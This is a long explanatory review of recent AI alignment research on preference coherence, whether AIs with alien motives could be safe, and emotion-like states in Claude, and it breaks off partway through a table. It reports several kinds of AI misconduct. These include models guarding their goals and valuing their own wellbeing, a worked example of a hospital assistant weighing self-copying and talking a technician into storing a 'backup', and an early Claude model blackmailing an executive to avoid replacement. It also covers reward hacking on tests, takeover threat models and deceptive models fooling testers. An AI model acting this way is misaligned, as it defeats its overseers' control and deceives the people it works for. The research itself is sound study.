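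Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's fitted utilities implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models also gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had been reversed. This resembles the goal-guarding that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, though Mazeika and colleagues note that it doesn't show current models actively resisting changes. But more capable models also gave lower ratings to outcomes that would give them coercive power.

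One of the trends may have made models less consistent. As models became more capable, their choices between money now and money later came closer to hyperbolic discounting, a pattern common in people, in which a reward loses value quickly over a short delay and more slowly after that. Suppose an agent divides the value of a sum t months away by 1 + 0.2t. It prefers $1,000 today to $1,100 next month, which it values at $917. But if both payments are a year further off, it values the $1,000 at $294 and the $1,100 at $306, so it plans to wait, then changes its mind when the year has passed and takes the $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the trend as a sign that capable models care about the distant future, but economists usually regard hyperbolic discounting as a classic human inconsistency.

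If a model has a single ranking of outcomes, developers can try to change it directly. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the choices of a citizens' assembly simulated by another language model. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

### How stable the preferences are

Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ranking stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, or placed them in the middle of a programming task.

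Changes to what a question seems to mean matter more. When a reader reran the comparisons about saving lives and stated that the people in the option not chosen would die, GPT-4o's preferences among nationalities and religions became much weaker. The first author replied that letting models reason before they answered also made them value different lives much more equally. The author agreed that the models have no single utility function, but thought their preferences were still meaningful. The claim about ten American lives therefore describes answers to one wording, given without reasoning first, and we can't infer from it what GPT-4o would advise a hospital to do.

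*Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new cases. If a model prefers saving ten whales to building a library, and saving a hundred whales to saving ten, it should also prefer saving a hundred whales to building the library. The paper uses 100 "ladders" of steadily better outcomes like these and compares each step with 30 unrelated statements. A coherent model should choose higher steps more often, but the models often did not. Reasoning seemed to help more than size did. The smallest version of one model scored 58.2% when it reasoned first, while two larger versions without reasoning scored 54.1% and 41.3%.

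The inconsistencies may also follow a pattern that random noise can't explain. If a model has a single ranking with some random noise, and picks tea over coffee 80% of the time and coffee over juice 70% of the time, it should pick tea over juice at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of this rule in every model and dataset it covers, and concludes that no single ranking with random noise could produce them. A model may instead switch between several rankings, as a person might judge a restaurant by its price one day and by its food the next. A utility function fitted to all the answers would then average these rankings, and could predict most choices without matching any one ranking.

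Other studies of newer models partly support the original trend. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) covers 20 models and finds fewer cycles in the more capable ones. The correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67 on questions from Quora. Some weaker models strongly favored whichever option came first or second, which can create cycles. Leaving those models out weakened the correlation to −0.60. On a second dataset, GDPval, the correlation among the remaining models was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models.

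How consistent a model looks also depends on the kind of choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports almost no cycles in choices between investment portfolios, with transitivity scores from 0.957 to 1.000. But the models broke another standard rule, that adding a third option should not change how someone compares the first two. Moral choices were less consistent. In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models each faced 12 sets of moral dilemmas, and a single ranking of principles fitted their choices in 36 of the 60 cases. The models applied the ranking decisively in only eight of those 36. GPT-5.2 did best, with choices that fitted a single ranking in ten of its 12 sets, and it applied the ranking decisively in six of those.

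### Whether models act on their preferences

A model that states consistent preferences but doesn't act on them would be much less worrying than the chess robot. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven newer models would work harder for outcomes they said they preferred.

They first repeated the forced-choice method and found preferences as orderly as before. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used to fit them. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that it was in a competition and that if it won, a sponsor would pay for an outcome, which was sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. Other language models judged the work without being told which outcome was at stake.

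Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since work done after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons with work done under the ordinary instructions. They did worse when winning would fund something harmful, and that work won 40.5% of comparisons with work done under a prompt that mentioned no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so the models' work was affected by training against harm but not by their expressed preferences.

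The result counts against treating an orderly ranking as evidence of a goal. But it concerns the quality of written work, and preferences might still affect which actions a model chooses. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) estimates preferences from choices between actions with uncertain outcomes. These estimates described models' later actions much better than the models' stated preferences did. Watching an assistant make decisions about a waiting list is therefore a better way to learn what it will do with one than asking which outcomes it prefers.

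### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues studied consistency by asking whether a model that repeatedly fails at a task fails in the same way each time, as it would if it were pursuing the wrong goal, or in different ways.

They divided a model's error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Hägele and colleagues define a model's incoherence as the share of its total error that comes from variance, which measures how widely its answers scatter around their average. The rest of the error comes from bias, the distance between that average and the right answer.

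| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 or 12, equally often | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 or 12, equally often | 11 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

If the correct answer is 10, the model that always outputs 12 and the one that alternates between 8 and 12 have the same squared error. But we could correct the consistent model by subtracting 2, and no correction that simple would work for the other.

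In the summer of 2025, Hägele and colleagues applied similar measures to Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems from SWE-bench, and safety questions, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. On the programming problems, they compared which automated tests a model's code passed on each attempt.

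Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions in every setting measured. When models reasoned about a problem for a long time and still failed, their failures tended to differ between attempts. Sonnet 4 gave a different response to one question about disconnection almost every time.

The effect of model size varied more. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as inconsistent or slightly more so, though that trend was noisy.

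Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues suggest that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

Averaging several answers reduced the inconsistency. If a model is equally likely to answer 8 or 12, averaging four independent answers reduces the variance from 4 to 1. Hägele and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini. But averaging can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a patient's record.

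### Criticism and revision

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects mainly to the definition of incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance. Under this definition, a model that almost never makes mistakes can still score close to 1. For example, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely competent, but nearly all of its error would be variance. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score 0. So a high score doesn't mean that a model is too confused to pursue a goal.

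A reader added that unpredictable behavior is sometimes the best strategy. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random, and the measure could treat that variation as noise.

According to the same critique, the paper's abstract emphasized the wrong results about size, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. Another of its objections is that the imitation test shows little about dangerous goals, because the small models' bias came from lack of ability rather than different goals. One of the paper's authors replied that some of these points were right and that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The author suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", although the abstract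 of *The Hot Mess of AI* on the ICLR conference website keeps the old term. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent, and call the finding about long tasks the most robust.

David Johnston, another participant in the discussion, defended the research. He argued that if an AI became very good at pursuing goals before it learned the right one, it should fail consistently, because it would pursue the wrong goal competently. In one experiment, an agent learned to run to the right in a video game instead of collecting a coin, and did so reliably. Finding mostly inconsistent errors is therefore some evidence against the scenario that worries people most, though Johnston was unsure how strong this evidence is.

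It would be weak evidence about an AI that hides its goal. Such an AI would try to do well on a science test or a programming problem, so its mistakes there would be unintentional. The critique's author expects a deceptive system to look friendly and "incoherent" while researchers measure it.

A separate problem is that models reason for longer on harder questions. A reader argued that the main finding might then be obvious, since harder questions cause more random mistakes without making a model's goals any worse. Hägele and colleagues had tried to rule this out by dividing each model's answers to the same question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer attempts were considerably more inconsistent, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

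This removes differences in difficulty between questions, but it can't show that longer reasoning causes the inconsistency. A short argument may support only one or two of a question's possible answers, while a long one could support any of them. The two groups of attempts would then differ because of the question, not the model. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, inconsistency fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length were the cause, inconsistency should have risen. Unusually long reasoning may instead be a sign that the model is struggling with that attempt.

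Studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, also have mixed results. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) finds only small gains in reliability over 24 months of model development. Larger models generally estimated their chances of success more accurately and handled disturbances better, but were often less consistent between runs. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

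In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by contrast, the most accurate agent on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, was also the most consistent. High accuracy by itself produces some of this consistency. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task will get the same result on two attempts half the time, while one with a 93% chance will do so about 87% of the time. Greater ability can therefore make an agent more consistent overall even if its remaining failures are just as erratic.

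### Consistent preferences and erratic mistakes

*Utility Engineering* and *The Hot Mess of AI* could both be right, although their conclusions seem opposed. Mazeika and colleagues combined 20 answers to each question, then checked whether a model's preferences between outcomes fit one ranking. Hägele and colleagues measured the variation between attempts, which combining answers hides. The hospital's assistant might always say that treating the sickest patients first is best, but still make a different mistake each afternoon when it schedules their appointments.

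Neither paper tested whether a system will keep pursuing a goal of its own through many different situations, which is the main concern of the theory of rational agents. Zhou and Ackerman's results suggest that a model could rank outcomes consistently without ever acting to bring them about. A model could also make erratic mistakes in individual steps but notice and correct them, as people do on long projects. Several readers of the critique pointed out that AI companies are working hard to build systems that can carry out long tasks, and such systems must recover from their errors.

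Hägele and colleagues take their results as evidence that future AI failures will resemble industrial accidents. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. An accident like this could kill many people, but the AI would not resist attempts to fix the problem.

Ordinary safeguards work better against erratic mistakes than against a wrong goal. Suppose the hospital runs three copies of its assistant and removes a patient from the waiting list only if at least two agree. If each copy wrongly votes to remove a patient 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the hospital will wrongly remove that patient 2.8% of the time. If all three copies have learned to treat shortening the list as the goal, they will vote the same way and the extra copies will not help.

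Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what people intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their experiments, since the questions had correct answers and the code either passed its tests or didn't. They expect variance and the first gap to shrink toward zero as models improve. Greater ability would not close the second gap, so it could come to account for most of the error where developers have rewarded the wrong thing. They therefore recommend paying relatively more attention to reward hacking and badly specified goals.

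## The dispute over alien motives, 2025 to 2026

Hägele and colleagues think future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that current methods will produce AIs that pursue wrong goals, because training gives them motives that no person would recognize. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that an AI with such motives could still be safe. He wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic.

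Carlsmith calls a motive "human-like" if it is built from concepts that people use, such as honesty, whether or not people have that motive. By this definition, a machine that wanted paperclips, in the ordinary sense of "paperclips", would have a human-like motive. An alien motive would involve a concept that people don't share. The dispute is therefore only partly about whether machines need human feelings.

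### From training to catastrophe

Carlsmith reconstructs Yudkowsky and Soares's argument roughly as follows:

1. Current training methods will give AIs a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. The world that such an AI most wants will be almost worthless to people.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over the world and reshape it to get what it wants.
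4. So if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, it will take over and create a world that is almost worthless to people.

Yudkowsky and Soares support the first premise with examples from biology. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they point out that squirrels hide nuts without planning for winter. Such planning takes a sophisticated brain, so natural selection produced a simple urge instead. Beavers plug holes when they hear running water but ignore leaks that experimenters have silenced. Yudkowsky and Soares think training gives AIs similar urges, because it strengthens whatever most easily produces rewarded behavior. They suspect that chatbots flatter users for this reason.

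An urge like this can look like the right goal until new options appear. A taste for sugar led our ancestors to nutritious food, but it leads people who can buy ice cream to eat badly.

Natural selection could not make early humans want to spread their genes, because they had no concept of genes. A language model, by contrast, learns what "honest" and "helpful" mean before developers start to shape its conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares grant in *If AIs are trained on human data* that this makes human-like motives more likely. But they compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which is enormously more likely but still hopeless. The comparison assumes that training chooses motives almost at random, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

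Carlsmith thinks that anyone who counts a model's misbehavior as evidence that alignment is hard should count its good behavior in unfamiliar situations as evidence that alignment is easier. A reader replied that good behavior is weak evidence if both theories predict it. An AI that cared only about reward would also behave well as long as it couldn't escape control. Carlsmith still finds the first premise plausible, and most of his essay is about what would follow if it were true.

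### Whether intelligence brings curiosity and empathy

Some people hope that any sufficiently intelligent machine would develop curiosity and empathy, because both are useful to us. In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine could get the same benefits in other ways. A curious person looks into an odd noise because finding out is satisfying, whereas a machine could decide whether to look by estimating the value of the information, meaning how much it expects to gain by finding out.

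Suppose the hospital's assistant notices a strange entry in a patient's record. Checking it takes 5 minutes and has a 2% chance of preventing a mistake that would take 600 minutes to fix. Checking saves an average of 0.02 × 600 = 12 minutes, which is more than the 5 it takes, so the assistant checks without feeling curious. It could also learn from experience which kinds of oddity tend to matter for reasons nobody foresees.

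A machine would not necessarily adopt human feelings just because they are pleasant. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants only to make titanium cubes and could rewrite itself to pursue happiness. It predicts that after the change it would never want to change back. But like Häggström's paperclip maximizer, it judges the change by its present goal, and it refuses because it would then make fewer cubes.

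*Human Values Are Contingent* presents empathy as an accident of human ancestry. It builds on Soares's earlier suggestion that people feel one another's pain because they use their own minds to understand others. An AI can't understand people this way, because it does not start with a human-like brain. It may not need empathy to predict people, just as a robot arm doesn't need blood.

These arguments show that a highly capable mind could lack our emotions, but not that any particular AI will. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as people do. They also reject the idea that AI will be coldly logical, and expect it to have odd priorities, perhaps even a distant counterpart to a sense of humor that would make no sense to us.

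### How a small error could ruin the future

The second premise depends on the claim that human values are fragile, meaning that if a powerful agent's values differ slightly from ours, the future it likes best may be worth almost nothing to us. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that shares every human value except the love of novelty. It might find the best possible day and repeat it forever.

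Such an error could stay hidden at first. Suppose the worth of a future is its comfort multiplied by its variety, and an AI that values only comfort has 10 units of effort to divide between them. While people force it to spend at least 4 units on each, it spends 6 on comfort and 4 on variety, which gives a future worth 24. The best division, 5 and 5, gives 25, so the AI looks almost perfectly aligned. Once it is powerful enough to ignore the limits, it spends all 10 units on comfort, which gives a future worth 10 × 0 = 0.

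The disaster depends on multiplying comfort by variety. If we added them instead, every division would be worth 10 and the AI's mistake would do no harm. Values are therefore fragile in this way only if the other goods lose their worth without the missing one. Carlsmith has yet to see anyone work out the general argument rigorously. He also notes that it seems to apply to people, since their values differ from one another's. Some values avoid the problem, such as wanting other people's values to be satisfied as well as one's own.

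An AI that cared about people only slightly might still spare a billionth of the universe for them, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the result would depend on exactly how it cared. It might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or enforce the morals of the 2020s forever. It might also alter people to suit its other preferences, as people might remove painful parasites from nature if they could. They don't think designers would have to list every human value perfectly, because an AI could in principle learn to do what people mean. However, they doubt that current methods can produce such an AI.

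### An AI that follows instructions

Carlsmith accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals would create a nearly worthless world if it pursued them hard enough. He concludes that developers should not try to build what Yudkowsky calls a "sovereign" AI, one with values so good that people could let it run the future without being able to stop it. Even a sovereign with perfect values would take control away from people, because it could do more good that way.

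Carlsmith wants an AI that follows instructions without "going rogue", for example by resisting shutdown or seizing power. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that roughly this kind of AI is a better goal for now, but they expect attempts to build one to fail.

Such an AI must be averse to rogue actions themselves, not only to their results. A consequentialist agent that wanted less lying might tell one lie to prevent five. The agent Carlsmith has in mind would refuse to tell that lie, even if it foresaw that refusing would lead it to tell five lies later. It would also obey an instruction to shut down, even though it could then obey no further instructions.

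Companies will also want AIs that pursue distant results, such as making money over ten years. Carlsmith thinks an AI could do this simply because the instruction requires it, without valuing the money. It would then have no reason to keep making money after its owner told it to stop.

An agent like this doesn't maximize one fixed utility function over time, so Omohundro and Yudkowsky's coherence arguments seem to count against it. Carlsmith replies that it can rank its options consistently at each moment even if the ranking changes later. He also thinks any disadvantage from inconsistency may be small, because among people, energy and charm seem to matter much more to success than immunity to money pumps.

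The agent's aversion doesn't have to rest on a human concept. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. If the first AI is safe because it won't lie to gain power, the second is also safe as long as schmonesty rules out the same lies. Similarly, two honest people may disagree about whether a surprise party involves dishonesty, and we wouldn't conclude from this that one of them is dangerous.

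### Weighing whether to go rogue

Carlsmith uses four quantities to describe an AI's reasons for and against going rogue. Suppose the hospital's assistant could copy itself to an outside computer, where the managers could neither change its goal nor switch it off.

| Quantity | Meaning | The assistant's case |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | How much the AI likes its best option that isn't rogue | Working under the managers' control is worth 60 |
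| Ambition | How much it wants the power it could gain | Escaping their control is worth 100 |
| Failure aversion | How much it wants to avoid a failed attempt | Getting caught is worth −50 |
| Inhibition | How averse it is to the rogue action itself | Copying itself without permission costs 20, whether or not it succeeds |

If the attempt has an 80% chance of success, it is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 − 20 = 50. That is less than 60, so the assistant stays. If better security cut the chance of success to 50%, the attempt would be worth only 5. If success were certain, it would be worth 80, and the assistant would leave. An inhibition above 40 would still make it stay.

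Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many preferences will almost certainly have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it will always want more matter and energy. Carlsmith answers that this gives the AI some ambition, but that its other motives may outweigh that ambition. He thinks they assume taking over would be so easy that the AI would have almost nothing to lose by trying. This may be true of a superintelligence, but Carlsmith is more concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, which people might still be able to contain and which could help make later systems safe.

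### The comparison with image classifiers

Programs that label pictures do not recognize things the way people do. A change too slight for a person to notice can make a program label a picture of a gorilla as a school bus. Yet these programs usually do well on pictures unlike those they were trained on. Carlsmith thinks that choosing an action that fits the instructions may be similar to choosing a picture that contains a cat, and that an AI with alien concepts could do it reliably enough.

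The comparison with an image classifier fails if the AI is deceiving its testers, which a classifier never does. Because of this danger, Carlsmith's plan requires developers to rule out deception before they treat good behavior in tests as a guide to behavior elsewhere.

It may also break down if the AI searches for clever plans, a problem an audience member raised when Carlsmith gave a talk on the essay in December 2025. Suppose an AI considers a million plans, of which 10,000 are dangerous, and its aversion to rogue actions rules out 99.9% of the dangerous ones, leaving ten. If the AI picked one of the remaining plans at random, it would pick a dangerous one about once in 100,000 times. But if dangerous plans tend to achieve the most, an AI that looks for the most effective plan may well choose one of those ten.

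Carlsmith agrees that intense search is a reason for concern, but he thinks a concept is more likely to fail when an AI tries to maximize it, as when someone asks a program for the most cat-like picture possible. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. An AI that does the same is less likely to push its concept of honesty to the point where it fails. The problem in the example remains, because there the AI maximizes something else and, in searching, finds options that its aversion doesn't cover.

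Yudkowsky and Soares raise a further objection in *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* They expect a superintelligence to constantly face situations radically unlike its training, because its intelligence would give it so many new options. Carlsmith hopes developers can avoid a leap into such unfamiliar situations by making an AI more capable only while it has no chance to go rogue, then testing it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. He compares this to getting to know someone well before trusting them with a dangerous job, and not giving them a mind-altering drug on their first day.

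Competition could make this impossible. Another member of the audience described a company that has just invented a new kind of AI and is only two months ahead of a rival with stolen technology. The company's managers want to put a million copies of the AI in charge of research immediately. Carlsmith agreed that safety methods developed for one kind of AI might not work for another.

Carlsmith also concedes that alien motives make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict. If we knew that a program recognized cats exactly as people do, we could guess which pictures would confuse it. If its concept of a cat is alien, developers have to rely on tests and on what they can learn about its internal workings. Carlsmith finds the idea of a superintelligence with alien motives extremely frightening, and he wants researchers to use earlier AIs to find an alternative.

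### The nearest permitted route

Yudkowsky and Soares's main answer is that intelligence itself makes an AI less likely to obey. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, they argue that solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and that programmers' rules are obstacles whenever they get in the way of the task. They also expect training to produce an imitation of obedience that fails as the AI grows more capable.

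An older name for this difficulty is "nearest unblocked strategy." Arbital's article of that title explains that if programmers penalize an AI's preferred plan, its next choice may be the most similar plan that escapes the penalty. For example, an AI told to make people happy might plan to give them heroin. If its programmers forbid heroin, it may look for another drug with the same effect.

The hospital's assistant could do something similar. It is averse to copying itself without permission, but it might persuade a technician to store a "backup" on an outside computer. If its inhibition doesn't cover this and the other numbers stay the same, the plan is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70. That is more than the 60 it gets from staying, so it asks the technician.

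Carlsmith accepts that this is a real problem, but points out that human-like motives would not solve it. An AI with a perfect human understanding of honesty might look for a completely honest way to take over. The danger comes from combining a strong long-term aim with rules that don't cover every route to it. Making the rules absolute could cause a different problem, because an AI that must never lie might become so preoccupied with the slightest risk of saying something false that it would be useless for anything else. Carlsmith therefore thinks inhibitions should be strong but finite, and that people should also reduce the number of routes available to the AI.

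One reader of the essay doubted that developers could make such inhibitions strong enough. Echoing Byrnes's account of Approval Reward, the reader argued that people follow norms partly because they want to see themselves as good. Current training mostly rewards results, so an AI might learn its rules only superficially, without making them part of its real aims. The reader preferred to make the AI's main goal keeping the people in charge informed and in control. The AI would then use its intelligence to support their control instead of looking for ways around it, though developers would still have to instill that goal correctly.

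Carlsmith's strongest point is that Yudkowsky and Soares argue that values are fragile but have no comparable argument about obedience. They would need to show that a slightly wrong aversion to rogue actions, one that worked throughout training, would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. An audience member suggested one way this could happen. An obedient AI lets people change its values, and some changes may make it less obedient. Once it stops obeying, it won't let anyone change it back. If each generation of AIs had a 1% chance of being lost in this way, the chance of getting through 100 generations without a loss would be only 37%. Carlsmith replied that obedient AIs could help people counteract the drift, which would work only if the risk kept falling from one generation to the next.

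### Where human concepts still matter

In January 2026, Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* described cases in which an AI's concepts might have to be much closer to ours. Philosophers often work out how a familiar concept applies to an unfamiliar case, for example by asking whether ordinary morality permits medical experiments on pigs. AIs will face many such cases, and some may have no objectively correct answer. People may still care whether an AI extends their concepts as they themselves would on reflection.

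Carlsmith expects advanced AIs to be capable of this kind of reasoning. The harder problem is getting them to use it instead of reasoning in some other way. This difficulty doesn't arise with most rogue behavior, because nobody needs subtle philosophy to see that an AI shouldn't kill people or escape from its developers. People also get many philosophical questions wrong without permanent harm.

Manipulation is his main example of a concept that AIs must get right. Suppose a patient asks a hospital's AI assistant whether to have an operation. The assistant can predict that she will agree if it mentions the 90% survival rate and refuse if it mentions the 10% death rate. It could give both figures, but it might also know how their order and its tone would affect her. Asking her how she would like to hear the facts doesn't solve the problem, because the wording of that question would influence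 her too. Almost everyone would call brainwashing manipulation, but people disagree about emotional appeals. An AI with a slightly different concept of manipulation could steer millions of people in ways they would have rejected if they had understood what it was doing.

Carlsmith suggests first building AIs that avoid obvious rogue behavior, then using them to study how to make later systems reason more like people. He admits that researchers may have to address manipulation earlier, because the AIs that help with this research will already be able to manipulate them. He recommends training AIs on good examples of people applying concepts to new cases, and studying how AIs' values change when the AIs reflect on those values.

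One commenter thought this plan underestimated the difficulty. Human judgments about philosophy are slow and expensive to collect, and no experiment can show whether an ethical conclusion is right. An AI that learned to satisfy human judges might become persuasive instead of wise. People also disagree so much that many of their ways of doing philosophy must be wrong. Developers would therefore have to either impose one tradition on everyone or reproduce all of them, including their mistakes.

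## Emotion-like states in language models, 2026

Researchers at Anthropic think training gives current language models something like a human character, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to have alien motives. Anthropic researchers have also altered one model's emotion-like states to see how its behavior changed.

### Why language models act like characters

A model learns about characters as well as emotions in pretraining. Suppose a story begins with Linda asking her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what David wants, what Linda doesn't know, and how someone torn between friendship and ambition might behave. By the end of pretraining, it can write many kinds of characters, including fictional robots.

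*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that post-training selects one of the characters a model can play, the "Assistant", and refines it. Each answer that developers reward is evidence about what sort of person the Assistant is, which may be why narrow training can change how a model behaves in general. On this account, someone who chats with Claude is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

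Some of the evidence comes from how models describe themselves. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, the researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, and the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Marks and colleagues think it very unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded this goal. It more likely came from stories about AI takeover, so a character built from human writing can also include human fears about machines.

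Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the Assistant's character explains. At one extreme, the model only simulates the Assistant, much as an operating system runs a program, and any goals belong to the character. At the other, the model has alien goals of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear. In between, post-training might, for example, create a simple mechanism that switches to whichever character keeps users engaged, even if none of the characters has that goal.

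An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own turns. They wrote a message in which a user says they will flip a coin and ask for a probability calculation if it lands heads, or for help poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stopped just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the pretrained version typically gave each result about half the time across 50 variations. Post-training had therefore changed what the model wrote for the user. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles which account is right.

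The character account may also become less complete. Programs have learned chess and Go by reinforcement learning alone, which shows that goal-directed behavior does not have to come from human characters. Marks and colleagues think that far more post-training could produce behavior of this kind in language models. However, they did not notice their account getting worse at predicting behavior in 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

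*The Persona Selection Model* calls AI assistants "astonishingly human-like", which one commenter considered an exaggeration. Models write whole files of code without getting tired or bored, then start the next session with no memory of the last. The commenter bet that a model trained on an alien civilization's writing would have more in common with current models than current models have with humans. Another reader answered that the alien model couldn't predict how a human would respond to a moral dilemma. This difference between the alien model and current models may matter more for alignment than their similarities, since an assistant that can predict human moral judgments can use them to guide its actions.

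### Finding emotions inside a model

If a model represents the Assistant as a character, it may also represent the character's emotions. Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, the long lists of numbers a model produces as it processes text. They wanted to know which patterns in these numbers corresponded to which emotions.

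They began with 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, they had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its activations from the 50th token onward, by which point the emotion should be clear. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions to get what they call an emotion vector. If activations consisted of only two numbers, and averaged (5, 3) in stories about fear and (4, 1) across all the stories, the vector for "afraid" would be (1, 2). They also removed any part of each vector that matched the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text.

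Researchers can measure an emotion's strength by how far the model's activations point in the direction of that emotion's vector. They can also add the vector to the activations or subtract it while the model runs, which they call steering.

The vectors respond to more than emotional words. The researchers wrote messages in which a user reports taking Tylenol, and changed only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. In a version where the user felt great and asked for more, the "terrified" vector was also more active at the dangerous dose, so it reflected the danger rather than the user's mood.

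Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. Its emotion-like states mostly represent whichever emotion is relevant to the text the model is reading or about to write, so they may follow a character's grief during a story and return to the Assistant's state afterwards. The researchers found no lasting activity that would amount to a human-like mood, but the model can use earlier parts of a conversation to keep track of the Assistant's emotions.

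### Emotions and preferences

The researchers next tested whether these states affect what the model says it prefers. They listed 64 activities and asked Claude to choose one from every possible pair, with each pair presented in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They then converted the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583.

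The researchers then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how active its emotion vectors were as it read the description. Activities with higher scores tended to activate the "blissful" vector more (correlation 0.71) and the "hostile" vector less (correlation −0.74).

A correlation could arise because the model represents good activities as pleasant, without the emotion affecting its choice. To test for an effect, the researchers steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Steering toward "blissful" raised the steered activities by an average of 212 Elo points, and steering toward "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that would otherwise be chosen half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after a 212-point gain and about 15% of the time after a 303-point loss. Across 35 emotions, those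 that correlated most strongly with preference also tended to change it most when used for steering.

Steering may have worked partly by changing how the model understood an activity. If it made the activity's description seem hostile, the model had a good reason to choose something else. The preferences were also only stated, and Zhou and Ackerman found that models don't work harder for outcomes they say they prefer.

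### Emotions and misconduct

The experiments on behavior are more directly relevant to alignment. In one set of tests, Claude plays Alex, an AI that handles a company's email. Alex reads that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. In one run, the "desperate" vector spiked as Claude noted that only seven minutes remained and decided to threaten to expose the executive's affair. The vector returned to normal when Claude resumed sending ordinary emails.

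Anthropic ran these tests on an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which resorted to blackmail 22% of the time without steering. The released version rarely does. Another set of tests gave the model programming tasks it could not complete honestly. One task was to write a function that added up a list of numbers faster than any correct solution could. The "desperate" vector rose with each failed attempt, spiked when the model considered a shortcut that would pass the tests without solving the general problem, and subsided once the shortcut passed. Steering showed that these states affected the model's behavior.

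| Change to the model | Effect on its conduct |
|---|---|
| More "desperate" | More blackmail and more reward hacking |
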